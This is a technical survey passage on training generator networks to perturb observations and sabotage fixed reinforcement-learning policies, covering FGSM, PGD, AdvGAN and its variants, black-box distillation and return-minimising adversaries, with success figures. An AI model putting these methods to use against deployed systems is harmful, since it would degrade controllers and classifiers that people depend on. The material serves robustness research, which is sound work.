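# Training a generator network to produce adversarial observations against a fixed reinforcement learning policy

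## What is attacked, and what does the attacker control?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and a small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can change its output completely. Because a policy's output is an action, anyone who can alter what the policy observes can make it lose a game or make a simulated robot fall over.

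An attacker can train a second network, the generator, to turn a clean observation into a harmful one in a single pass. Most other attacks of this kind work out each alteration from scratch. The parameters of the policy under attack, the victim, stay fixed while the generator trains. Training often includes a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered observations from clean ones. The generator is penalized whenever the discriminator detects its output. Researchers run such attacks on simulated games and control tasks, mostly to measure how robust a policy is.

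### A policy that plays Pong

The Atari game Pong, a simple video version of table tennis, is a useful example. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a network called DQN (deep Q-network) on Pong and six other games from the screen image alone. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, calls this "end-to-end" because it uses no hand-crafted features to get from raw pixels to joystick actions. Preprocessing turns each frame grey and reduces it to 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives the last four frames together because a single frame does not show which way the ball is travelling.

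The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), written $(S, A, p, r, \gamma)$. In Pong, a state $s$ in $S$ holds the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. $A$ is the set of actions, in effect up, down and stay put. The transition function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward $r_t$ is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost, so the total for a game is between −21 and +21. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy receives only images of the state, but papers on these attacks mostly write $s$ for both.

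A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its success is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ to the end of the game at time $T$:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point lost a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point lost at once. The Q function is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

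$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

If the ball is heading for the bottom corner and the paddle is in the middle, "down" has a higher Q-value than "up". The second equality, the Bellman equation, relates the value of one step to the value of the next, so a network can learn Q from single steps of play without waiting for the final score. A network that estimates Q is called a critic. DQN is both a critic and a policy. It has one output per action, each estimating that action's Q-value under the best possible play, and it takes the action with the largest estimate.

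### Changing the observation and nothing else

The attacker sits between the screen and the policy. When the true state is $s$, the attacker passes on an altered version $s'$, and the victim draws its action from $\pi(a \mid s')$. The game then responds to that action from the true state, according to $p(s_{t+1} \mid s, a)$, so the attacker can do damage only through the victim's action. In Pong, for example, the attacker alters the frame so that the victim moves its paddle up while the real ball continues towards the bottom corner, and the victim loses the point.

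Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally defined this setting in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their three-state example, the policy that is best without an attack earns nothing when the attacker always shows it the wrong state, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected because it ignores its observations. Their analysis assumes that the attacker's alteration depends only on the current state and does not change over time. A trained generator that reads one observation and then stays frozen fits this description well.

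The attack also assumes that the victim policy is fixed, which is fairly realistic. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists four targets besides observations, which are the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Poisoning the rewards corrupts what an agent learns during training, whereas an observation attack misleads a finished policy during play without changing it. A hostile opponent attacks through its own actions in the game. Gleave and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid that beat its victim in 86% of episodes without ever standing up, by lying in positions that confused it.

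### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could show the victim anything at all would have a trivial job: swap in a frame from another moment of the game. Researchers therefore cap the size of the change. The usual cap, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, applies to every input number separately:

$$|s'_i - s_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The attacker can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, which is a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a generator attack on policies that act from images, sets $\epsilon = 8/255$ on pixel values from 0 to 1. This is eight brightness levels out of 255, or about 3% of the range. The attack enforces the limit by clipping the output of its generator $G$ to the interval from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ before adding it to the frame. It then clips the sum to keep every pixel between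 0 and 1.

A three per cent change can have a large effect because it applies to every number in the image at once. A colour frame of 84 by 84 pixels has three channels, so the attacker can change 21,168 values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why this count matters, using a single linear unit whose $n$ weights have average size $m$. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. That is about $664m$ for the colour frame, whereas changing one value from black to white shifts the output by $m$ on average. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because it lowers the output about as often as it raises it. Goodfellow et al. argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to the same effect.

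### Finding the harmful direction with gradients

For a real network the gradient takes the place of the weights. Let $J(\theta, s, y)$ be a loss that is large when a network with parameters $\theta$ gives an answer far from $y$ on input $s$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from the same 2014 paper, takes one step of full size:

$$s' = s + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_s J(\theta, s, y)\right)$$

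Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$s^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(s^{(k)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_s J(\theta, s^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence concerns the loss $J$ for image classifiers. An attacker targeting a policy wants a low return, and a high $J$ at one step is only a proxy for that.

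FGSM needs a correct label $y$, which a classifier's training images have but a frame of Pong lacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assumed that the trained policy plays well and used its most probable action as the label. The loss is then the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities and a distribution with all its weight on that action, and FGSM pushes the policy away from choosing it. DQN always takes the action with the largest Q-value, and a tiny change in the pixels rarely alters which action that is, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack, they turned the Q-values into smooth probabilities with a softmax and left the victim itself unchanged.

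The tests covered four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases a budget of just 0.001 cut the return by half or more, and policies trained with DQN tended to suffer most. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently attacked a Pong policy with FGSM at about the same time. Their comparison with random noise supports the linear argument: noise of up to 0.02 had little effect on the policy, while FGSM did serious damage at far smaller sizes. The attack is still used to check robustness, as in *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a software tool for testing policies, which applies it to a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley.

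The budget of 0.001 in the 2017 experiments works only if the attacker can change the pixel values after their conversion, at the input of the network. One brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the altered frames become identical to the originals when saved as ordinary images. A change of 8/255 is large enough to remain after rounding and could in principle be made earlier, in the image itself.

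Huang and colleagues also tested a budget that limits the sum of all changes (the $\ell_1$ norm) to $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs, which lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. Their input of four grey frames has 28,224 values, so $\epsilon = 0.001$ allows about 28 full changes from black to white. In one Pong example, the best attack within an $\ell_1$ budget drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy lost the point. For a given $\epsilon$, these concentrated attacks lowered the return the most, but a person could see them.

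### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the victim's gradients. An attacker with white-box access has the victim's parameters and can compute these gradients, while a black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters. In SEBA, the black-box attacker has query access, so it can submit any observation to the victim and see which action the victim takes. The black-box attacker in the 2017 Atari experiments sends the victim no queries. It uses the game simulator to train a substitute policy, computes FGSM perturbations on the substitute, and applies them to the victim's observations. This transfer attack was less effective than the white-box attack, and weaker again when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm from the victim's, but it still lowered the return substantially in most games.

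It helps to distinguish what attackers know from what they can do. Vassilev does this in a presentation of the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, using "black-box" and "gray-box" to describe an attacker's knowledge and treating query access as a capability. An attacker with unlimited queries while preparing an attack may have none while carrying it out, and per-step methods and trained generators differ most in the query access they need at each stage.

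### Two networks in competition

The discriminator comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing realistic images that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced with a comparison to counterfeiters and police. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an imitation of the data, for instance a picture of a handwritten digit. A discriminator $D$ puts out the probability that a picture $x$ is real. Both networks train on one quantity, which the discriminator pushes up and the generator pushes down:

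$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The first term is high when $D$ accepts real pictures, the second is high when $D$ rejects imitations, and training alternates between updates to $D$ and updates to $G$. With networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the imitations follow the distribution of the real data exactly and $D$'s best answer is always one half. Real training only approximates this solution, so *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes the alternating updates as practical methods rather than exact solvers. In an observation attack, $G$ receives the clean frame instead of the noise used in an ordinary GAN, and its loss gains a term for the harm done to the victim. AdvGAN, an attack on image classifiers, uses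 the same arrangement.

### Why train a generator at all

The usual reason for training a generator is speed. A policy that reads a screen at 60 frames per second leaves an attacker 16.7 milliseconds per frame. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and colleagues (2021) argue that attacks which solve an optimisation problem at every step are too slow for this, and that some also need to try several altered versions of the same moment, which a running game does not allow. The argument is weaker against the simplest attacks, because the paper reports that earlier gradient methods take only about 1.8 milliseconds per perturbation. But ten steps of PGD at that speed would take about 18 milliseconds, which is over the limit.

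One approach computed a single fixed pattern in advance and added it to every frame, which took about 0.027 milliseconds each time. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) reports that such patterns require tens to thousands of forward and backward passes beforehand and none afterwards. It also rates them as less effective than other attacks, because the same pattern must work for every observation.

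A generator is a middle option between adding one fixed pattern to every frame and computing a gradient at every step. The attacker trains it once, which in SEBA takes 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each, split equally between a critic and the generator with its discriminator. The trained generator then produces a perturbation specific to each frame in one forward pass, without gradients or queries to the victim.

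## How does AdvGAN train a generator to fool a fixed classifier?

AdvGAN attacks image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of several classes. A classifier is easier to attack than a policy because it labels each picture independently, and the attacker can check immediately whether the label changed. Training one network to attack another slightly predates AdvGAN, and the first versions did not use a discriminator.

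### A generator with only a distance penalty

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network $g$ to redraw a picture $x$ so that a fixed classifier $f$ assigns it to a class $t$ of the attacker's choice. They compared this to artistic style transfer, where a single pass through a trained network had replaced a slow gradient descent on every picture. Their loss has two terms:

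$$\beta\, L_2\big(g(x),\, x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\ r(f(x), t)\big)$$

The first term keeps the new picture close to the old one. The second compares the classifier's output on the new picture with a goal $r$, which is its output on the clean picture, changed so that class $t$ ranks highest. Suppose the classifier gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and almost none of being a 7. To make the classifier choose 7, $r$ sets the entry for 7 to 1.5 times the largest value and rescales the list to sum to one, which gives about 0.55 for the 7 and 0.36 for the 3. The other classes keep their order, so the picture needs to change less. Training needs no correct labels because the goal comes from the classifier's own outputs.

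Baluja and Fischer froze the classifier's weights but still passed the error gradient back through them to $g$. A larger weight $\beta$ keeps the output closer to the original image but lowers the success rate. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, cutting $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised one network's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9% but distorted the digits more.

The attack transferred poorly. A network that succeeded on 82.5% of digits against its own classifier succeeded on only 15.7% against another with the same architecture but different starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised that figure to 34.7%. The attack also had a weakness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When $g$ had to produce only a perturbation, it learned to ignore most of its input and add nearly the same pattern to every photograph. A generator can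 therefore behave much like the fixed-pattern attack while requiring more computation, even though its design allows a different perturbation for each picture.

### AdvGAN's three losses

Baluja and Fischer suggested that a GAN discriminator might make the output more realistic. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) independently built an attack of this kind, AdvGAN, in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. AdvGAN's generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. The altered image $x + G(x)$ goes to both the fixed classifier, which provides the attack loss, and the discriminator, which provides the realism loss.

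The attack loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell_f\big(x + G(x),\, t\big)\right]$$

where $\ell_f$ is small when the classifier assigns the altered picture to class $t$. In the experiments, $\ell_f$ was the gap between the highest score of any other class and the score of $t$, with a floor at zero. Once $t$ has the highest score the loss is zero, and for that picture only the realism and size terms still push on the generator. For an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do, the generator instead pushes the prediction away from the true class.

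The realism loss is the GAN objective with altered pictures in place of imitations:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)\right]$$

Xiao and colleagues drew the real pictures from the original class, so an altered 3 has to pass for a real 3. They replaced the logarithms with squared errors in practice, because training was then more stable. The last term penalizes large perturbations:

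$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max\big(0,\ \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c\big)\right]$$

A perturbation whose $L_2$ length is below $c$ costs nothing, and above $c$ the cost grows with the excess. The full objective is

$$\min_G \max_D\ L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives the discriminator's output more influence and a larger $\beta$ makes perturbations smaller, but both lower the success rate somewhat. Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, tried five values of each weight between 0.0001 and 1, using the same three losses with a different generator. Giving the attack loss more relative weight raised the success rate, but the average of success and image similarity fell when the other two terms became too weak. They chose 0.01 for both weights. The attack does not need the discriminator, since a version without it still fooled the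 classifier on most digits.

The hinge loss only softly limits the total length of a perturbation, so it does not enforce a perturbation budget, and a single pixel may still change a great deal. Xiao and colleagues therefore also limited the change to each pixel, to 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST and 8/255 of it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The MNIST limit is nearly ten times the 8/255 that SEBA uses, which matters when comparing success rates.

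The discriminator appears only in $L_{\text{GAN}}$, so, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *GE-AdvGAN*, it does not assess whether the perturbation fools the classifier. That information reaches the generator's weights $W_G$ through the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial W_G} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\big(x + G(x)\big)} \cdot \frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial W_G}$$

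The first factor is a gradient with respect to the pixels. FGSM uses the sign of this kind of gradient to perturb a single picture, while AdvGAN uses the gradient to adjust the generator, which can then produce suitable perturbations for similar pictures without a new gradient.

### Access during training and afterwards

Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox". The attacker needs the classifier's parameters and gradients while training the generator, but doesn't need access to the classifier afterwards. Training requires the same knowledge of the classifier as FGSM does.

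In the black-box version, the attacker can only submit pictures to the classifier and record its outputs. The attacker first trains a copy of the classifier to reproduce those outputs, a method called distillation, and then trains the generator against the copy. This works badly if the attacker trains the copy only once, on clean pictures. The copy may then match the original's outputs on clean pictures but not on altered ones, so the generator can learn alterations that fool only the copy.

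AdvGAN's remedy is to alternate. The generator and discriminator train against the current copy, the attacker submits the newly altered pictures to the real classifier, and the copy then trains on those answers together with the answers for clean pictures. Each round corrects the copy on the pictures that the generator currently produces. The success rates were:

| Classifier under attack | Copy trained once | Copy retrained on the generator's outputs |
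|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Retraining probably added so little for model C because the copy had the same architecture. It helped most where the attacker had guessed the wrong architecture, as a black-box attacker usually will. Retraining requires a new set of queries in every round of training.

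### Speed and realism

Once trained, AdvGAN altered 1,000 pictures in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that solves an optimisation problem for each picture took over three hours. Xie and colleagues measured a wider gap on CIFAR-10, where a generator altered 10,000 pictures in 0.12 seconds, while FGSM took 2.60 seconds and its ten-step version took about 17. The generator is faster because it avoids the forward and backward pass through the classifier. As Baluja and Fischer note, this saves time only if the generator is not much larger than the network it attacks, and policy networks are often small.

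These times exclude training. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images and found that a generator used less total compute, including training, than attacks with many gradient steps after about 600 to 8,000 images, depending on the detector.

To test realism, Xiao and colleagues altered 100 ImageNet-style photographs, and every altered version fooled the Inception-v3 classifier. Fifty online workers saw each original next to its altered version for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered photograph in 49.4% of 500 choices, which is about chance. But each pixel could change by at most 0.01, and the study did not test photographs from a generator trained without a discriminator, so the small limit may explain the result as well as the discriminator does.

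### Classifiers trained to resist attack

Adversarial training, the main defence in these experiments, trains the classifier on altered pictures with their correct labels. Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN against an undefended classifier, then tested its altered pictures on defended classifiers with the same architecture. The pictures fooled the defended classifiers 5.6% to 18.7% of the time on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN beat FGSM in 14 of 15 comparisons, but its success rates were far below the 90% or more it reached against undefended classifiers.

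The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. An informed attacker would train the generator on the defended classifier itself, and a public contest provides one measurement of that case. Mądry and colleagues had released an adversarially trained MNIST classifier and invited attacks with a budget of 0.3. AdvGAN reduced its accuracy to 88.93%, so it fooled the classifier on about 11% of digits. Its black-box version left the accuracy at 92.76% and heads the black-box table of the *mnist challenge*, the contest's own page. (Zhu and colleagues mistakenly quote 92.76% as the attack's success rate.)

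Xiao and colleagues compared the network's 88.93% accuracy under AdvGAN with about 93.7% under PGD, but they did not use PGD at full strength. Mądry and colleagues had already reduced their MNIST network's accuracy to 89.3% using PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) later reported 88.21% with carefully tuned PGD, possibly on a different released copy of the network. The generator therefore roughly matched a strong gradient attack on this classifier.

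### Later versions

*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) gives the generator the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer, joined to random noise, instead of the image. It uses this input because earlier work had found a classifier's internal features to be especially sensitive to perturbations. The generator uses the features as a description of the image and produces a complete altered image from them, without perturbing the features themselves.

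AdvGAN++ raised the success rate from 94.7% to 97.2% on the undefended ResNet-32, and to between 20% and 43% on defended classifiers. The comparison favours AdvGAN++ because any wrong class counts as a success for it, whereas Xiao and colleagues mostly aimed for a particular one. AdvGAN++ also loses the main advantage of the semi-whitebox setting, because the attacker has to run the classifier's layers on every new picture.

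Work since 2024 has concentrated on transfer to other classifiers. NODE-AdvGAN keeps AdvGAN's losses but builds the perturbation in five small steps, using a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that specifies how the picture should change at each moment. Against the CIFAR-10 classifier DenseNet121, it succeeded on 87.1% of pictures, compared with 74.7% for AdvGAN, and its pictures stayed closer to the originals. It was nine times slower, and a gradient attack with momentum had a higher success rate on ResNet34 (97.5% compared with 89.4%). Xie and colleagues found that training with a smaller limit on the perturbation (10/255) than the attack later uses (15/255) improves transfer, including for the original AdvGAN. They suggest that a tight limit may force the generator to learn weaknesses that many classifiers share.

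GE-AdvGAN changes the pixel gradient in the chain rule above. It makes several noisy copies of the altered picture, varies their frequency content at random, averages the gradients and passes only the signs of the average to the generator. When both methods were trained against Inception-v3, GE-AdvGAN had a 90.9% success rate on the related Inception-v4, compared with 36.5% for AdvGAN. In the same experiment, AdvGAN fooled Inception-v3 itself on only 54.7% of pictures. Xiao and colleagues had reported 100% on Inception-v3, even with a much smaller perturbation limit and the harder task of making the classifier output a chosen class. The two results are hard to reconcile and suggest AdvGAN's performance depends heavily on how it is trained.

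GE-AdvGAN also scored lower in independent testing. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that many earlier comparisons had been unfair, so it tested seven generator attacks under the same conditions. GE-AdvGAN averaged 52% across eight classifiers and five defences. The best generator, which is trained to push the classifier's internal features away from their clean values, averaged 75%. *NAT* (2025) trains each generator to disrupt a single neuron, and improves transfer by more than 20% by using a few queries to try several generators' outputs on the target. The gains of GE-AdvGAN and NODE-AdvGAN came from a better attack gradient and a better generator, and the discriminator's role did not change.

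### From a classifier to a policy

AdvGAN's untargeted loss needs the true class of each picture, and its discriminator needs real pictures from that class. A frame of Pong has no class, so the attacker can again use the policy's preferred action as the label, or work from the outputs alone, as Baluja and Fischer did. Neither substitute measures harm to the policy, because a wrong action may not reduce its reward, whereas any wrong class counts as a success against a classifier. For example, moving the paddle the wrong way for one step rarely loses the point if the ball is travelling towards the opponent.

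AdvGAN also trains on a fixed set of images, and altering one has no effect on the next. In a game, an altered frame changes the victim's action, which changes the next frame the generator receives. A generator trained only on frames from normal play would soon receive frames of positions that a competent player never reaches. The attacker therefore needs to collect frames while the attack is running, and the distribution of those frames shifts each time the generator improves. The victim may lose a point many steps after the frame that caused the loss, and most games provide no gradient connecting the two.

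## What should the generator minimise when the victim acts over many steps?

The generator should minimise the victim's return. The return depends on everything that follows an altered frame, including the generator's later alterations, so its training has to account for the later effects of each alteration. Because the victim is fixed, choosing the alterations is an ordinary Markov decision process that standard reinforcement learning can solve.

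### The attacker's decision process

For the attacker, a victim that never changes is just another part of the game. At each step the attacker sees the true state $s_t$ and chooses an altered observation $s'_t$ from $B(s_t)$, the set that the budget allows. The victim acts on $s'_t$, and the game continues from $s_t$. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues merged the victim and the game into a single transition function:

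$$\hat p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, s'_t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s'_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)$$

The attacker's reward is $-r_t$, the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker therefore faces a new MDP with the same states as the game, and its actions are the altered observations it shows the victim. The transition probabilities $\hat p$ of this MDP stay fixed because neither the victim's policy nor the rules of the game change over time.

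The lowest return that the attacker can force from each state, $V(s)$, satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$V(s_t) = \min_{s'_t \in B(s_t)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s'_t) \sum_{s_{t+1}} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

The equation is a contraction, so applying its right-hand side repeatedly to any first guess brings the guess closer to the true $V$. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the error halves about every 69 rounds.

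An MDP of this kind has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The strongest attack is therefore a fixed function from states to altered observations, which is also the form of a trained generator. In principle, freezing the generator after training doesn't weaken the attack, provided that the generator's input contains enough of the state, as the last four frames of Pong roughly do. The victim must also have no memory, because any memory would be part of the state but missing from that input.

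If the victim keeps learning, $\pi$ and therefore $\hat p$ change, so a generator trained on the old victim goes out of date. The problem is harder still if the victim adapts to the attack. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which no victim policy is best in every state, because doing better in one state means doing worse in another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that even against a fixed attacker, the victim has the harder task, because it faces a partially observable process and may need to remember earlier observations to act well.

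### Why the next reward is a poor target

Suppose the victim starts with a choice between two actions. Action L gives a reward of 1 and leads to a room where the victim receives 5 more whatever the attacker does. Action R gives a reward of 2 and leads to a ledge, where the victim receives 5 more if left alone and loses 10 if deceived. Without an attack, the victim takes R and receives 7 in total. Assume that the attacker's budget is large enough to control the victim's choice both at the start and on the ledge, and ignore discounting.

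An attacker who minimises the next reward compares 1 with 2 and forces L. The victim still collects 6, because the attack has steered it away from the only place where it could lose heavily. An attacker who minimises the return works backwards from the ledge, which is worth −10 under attack. The value of the start is then

$$V(\text{start}) = \min(1 + 5,\ 2 - 10) = -8$$

This attacker leaves the first observation alone, waits for the victim to reach the ledge and deceives it there. With discounting, waiting is better whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/15, since then $2 - 10\gamma < 1 + 5\gamma$. Minimising only the next reward is the same as setting $\gamma$ to zero.

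In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call attacks that treat each step separately "myopic". In a small grid world from the 2021 paper on the learned adversary, a planned attack repeatedly drove the victim into a trap, although the attacker could only shift the position that the victim observed by one cell. The victim's policy was an exact table with no neural network.

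### Changing the victim's preferred action

The simplest training signal rewards the generator for any change in the victim's action probabilities:

$$L_{\text{action}}(G) = -\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s + G(s))\big)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. Zhang and colleagues used it in a per-step attack called maximal action difference (MAD), and the FGSM attack on Atari policies has much the same aim. The attacker needs the victim's gradients but no rewards or critic. The divergence is at its minimum when the clean and perturbed observations are equal, so its gradient there is zero. A generator that initially adds no perturbation would therefore never learn.

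A theorem in the 2020 paper partly explains why this signal works. It shows that the best attack can reduce the victim's return by at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that the budget allows. An attack that hardly changes the victim's actions therefore can't do much harm. But the theorem doesn't imply that a large change is harmful, and the bound is very loose, because the constant is $2\left(1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right)$ times the largest possible reward, or about 19,800 times that reward when $\gamma = 0.99$.

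In the example with the ledge, this signal pushes the victim from R to L and leaves it with 6. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in a grid world. The best and worst routes pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction, so an attack that always changes the preferred action keeps the victim off the worst route. Letting the attacker skip some steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because it still can't control which wrong action the victim takes at the steps it attacks, and some wrong actions are much worse than others.

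### Sending a critic's gradient through the victim

A critic can tell the generator which wrong actions are costly. The loss is the critic's estimate for the action that the victim takes on the altered observation:

$$L_{\text{critic}}(G) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[Q\big(s,\ \pi(s + G(s))\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi(s')$ is a single continuous action, such as the forces at a robot's joints. For discrete actions, the generator can instead minimise the average of $Q(s,a)$ weighted by $\pi(a \mid s')$. The gradient flows from the critic to the action, through the victim to the altered observation, and then into the generator.

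The first argument of $Q$ has to be the true state, because the game continues from there. An earlier per-step attack by Pattanaik and colleagues used the altered observation both as this argument and as the victim's input. Its gradient therefore also favoured observations that have a low $Q$ whatever action the victim takes. Zhang and colleagues found that using the true state in $Q$ worked better.

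This signal requires the gradients of the victim and of a critic that estimates the value of each action, but such a critic is often missing. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, learns only the value of each state, $V(s)$. An attacker can minimise $V(s')$ instead, but this finds observations that look like bad situations, which may not cause the victim to act badly. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, this version left the victim with a return of 4,589 out of 4,620.

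Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the Robust Sarsa attack, trains a new critic on the fixed victim's play. An extra term in the critic's loss stops its value estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, so that the gradient gives a reliable direction. With this critic, the attack reduced the victim's return on Walker2d to 914.

Even an accurate critic of this kind can mislead the attacker, because it estimates the return that follows if the victim acts on true observations from the next step onwards. In the example, its estimates are 6 for L and 7 for R, so the attacker forces L and the victim's return is 6, the same result as minimising the next reward. Qiaoben and colleagues call the assumption of true later observations "pessimistic", because it leads the attacker to underestimate the harm that its later alterations will do. Robust Sarsa has the same problem, since its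 critic also learns from play without an attack.

### Learning from reward alone

The attacker can also treat the generator as a policy in its own decision process and train it by trial and error. The learned optimal adversary of Zhang and colleagues, which appears as OPTIMAL in later comparisons, works this way. A network $\nu_\phi$ gives a probability distribution over perturbations. At each step the attack draws a perturbation $\Delta_t$ from it, clips the altered observation to the budget, shows it to the victim and records the victim's reward with the sign reversed. In its basic form, the update follows the gradient

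$$\nabla_\phi J = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \nu_\phi(\Delta_t \mid s_t)\, R_t\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the victim's return from step $t$. Perturbations that precede low returns become more likely. The experiments used PPO, which refines this update and limits the size of each change. The attacker needs neither the victim's gradients nor its parameters, but it must be able to run the victim many times and observe the rewards. The returns already include the effect of later perturbations, so this signal is not short-sighted.

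Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Robust Sarsa nearly stopped the four-legged Ant, reducing its return from 5,687 to 268. The learned adversary made it move backwards, for a return of −872. For both attacks, the paper reports the lowest return over many settings of the training parameters, so these figures show what an attacker can achieve after many attempts.

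This approach works poorly when observations are images. Ant's observation has 111 numbers, but the Pong policy receives 28,224, and the attacker has to choose a change to each one. A single return measures how well the whole perturbation worked, but not which pixels were responsible. Sun and colleagues trained this attacker on 13 combinations of an Atari game and a victim, and it generally did about as little harm as random noise. For example, a DQN victim in Pong still won by 20 points. But the budgets were very small, and longer training might have helped.

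### Turning the victim into the attacker's critic

Backpropagating through the victim avoids this guesswork, and it doesn't have to be short-sighted. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, placed a generator $g_\theta$ in front of a frozen DQN and trained the two together as if they were a new DQN. They based the generator on Baluja and Fischer's transformation network and used no discriminator. The attacker chooses a new reward $r^A$, which can be anything, and the loss is the usual error in the Bellman equation:

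$$L(\theta) = \left(r^A_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q\big(s_{t+1} + g_\theta(s_{t+1}),\, a\big) - Q\big(s_t + g_\theta(s_t),\, a_t\big)\right)^2$$

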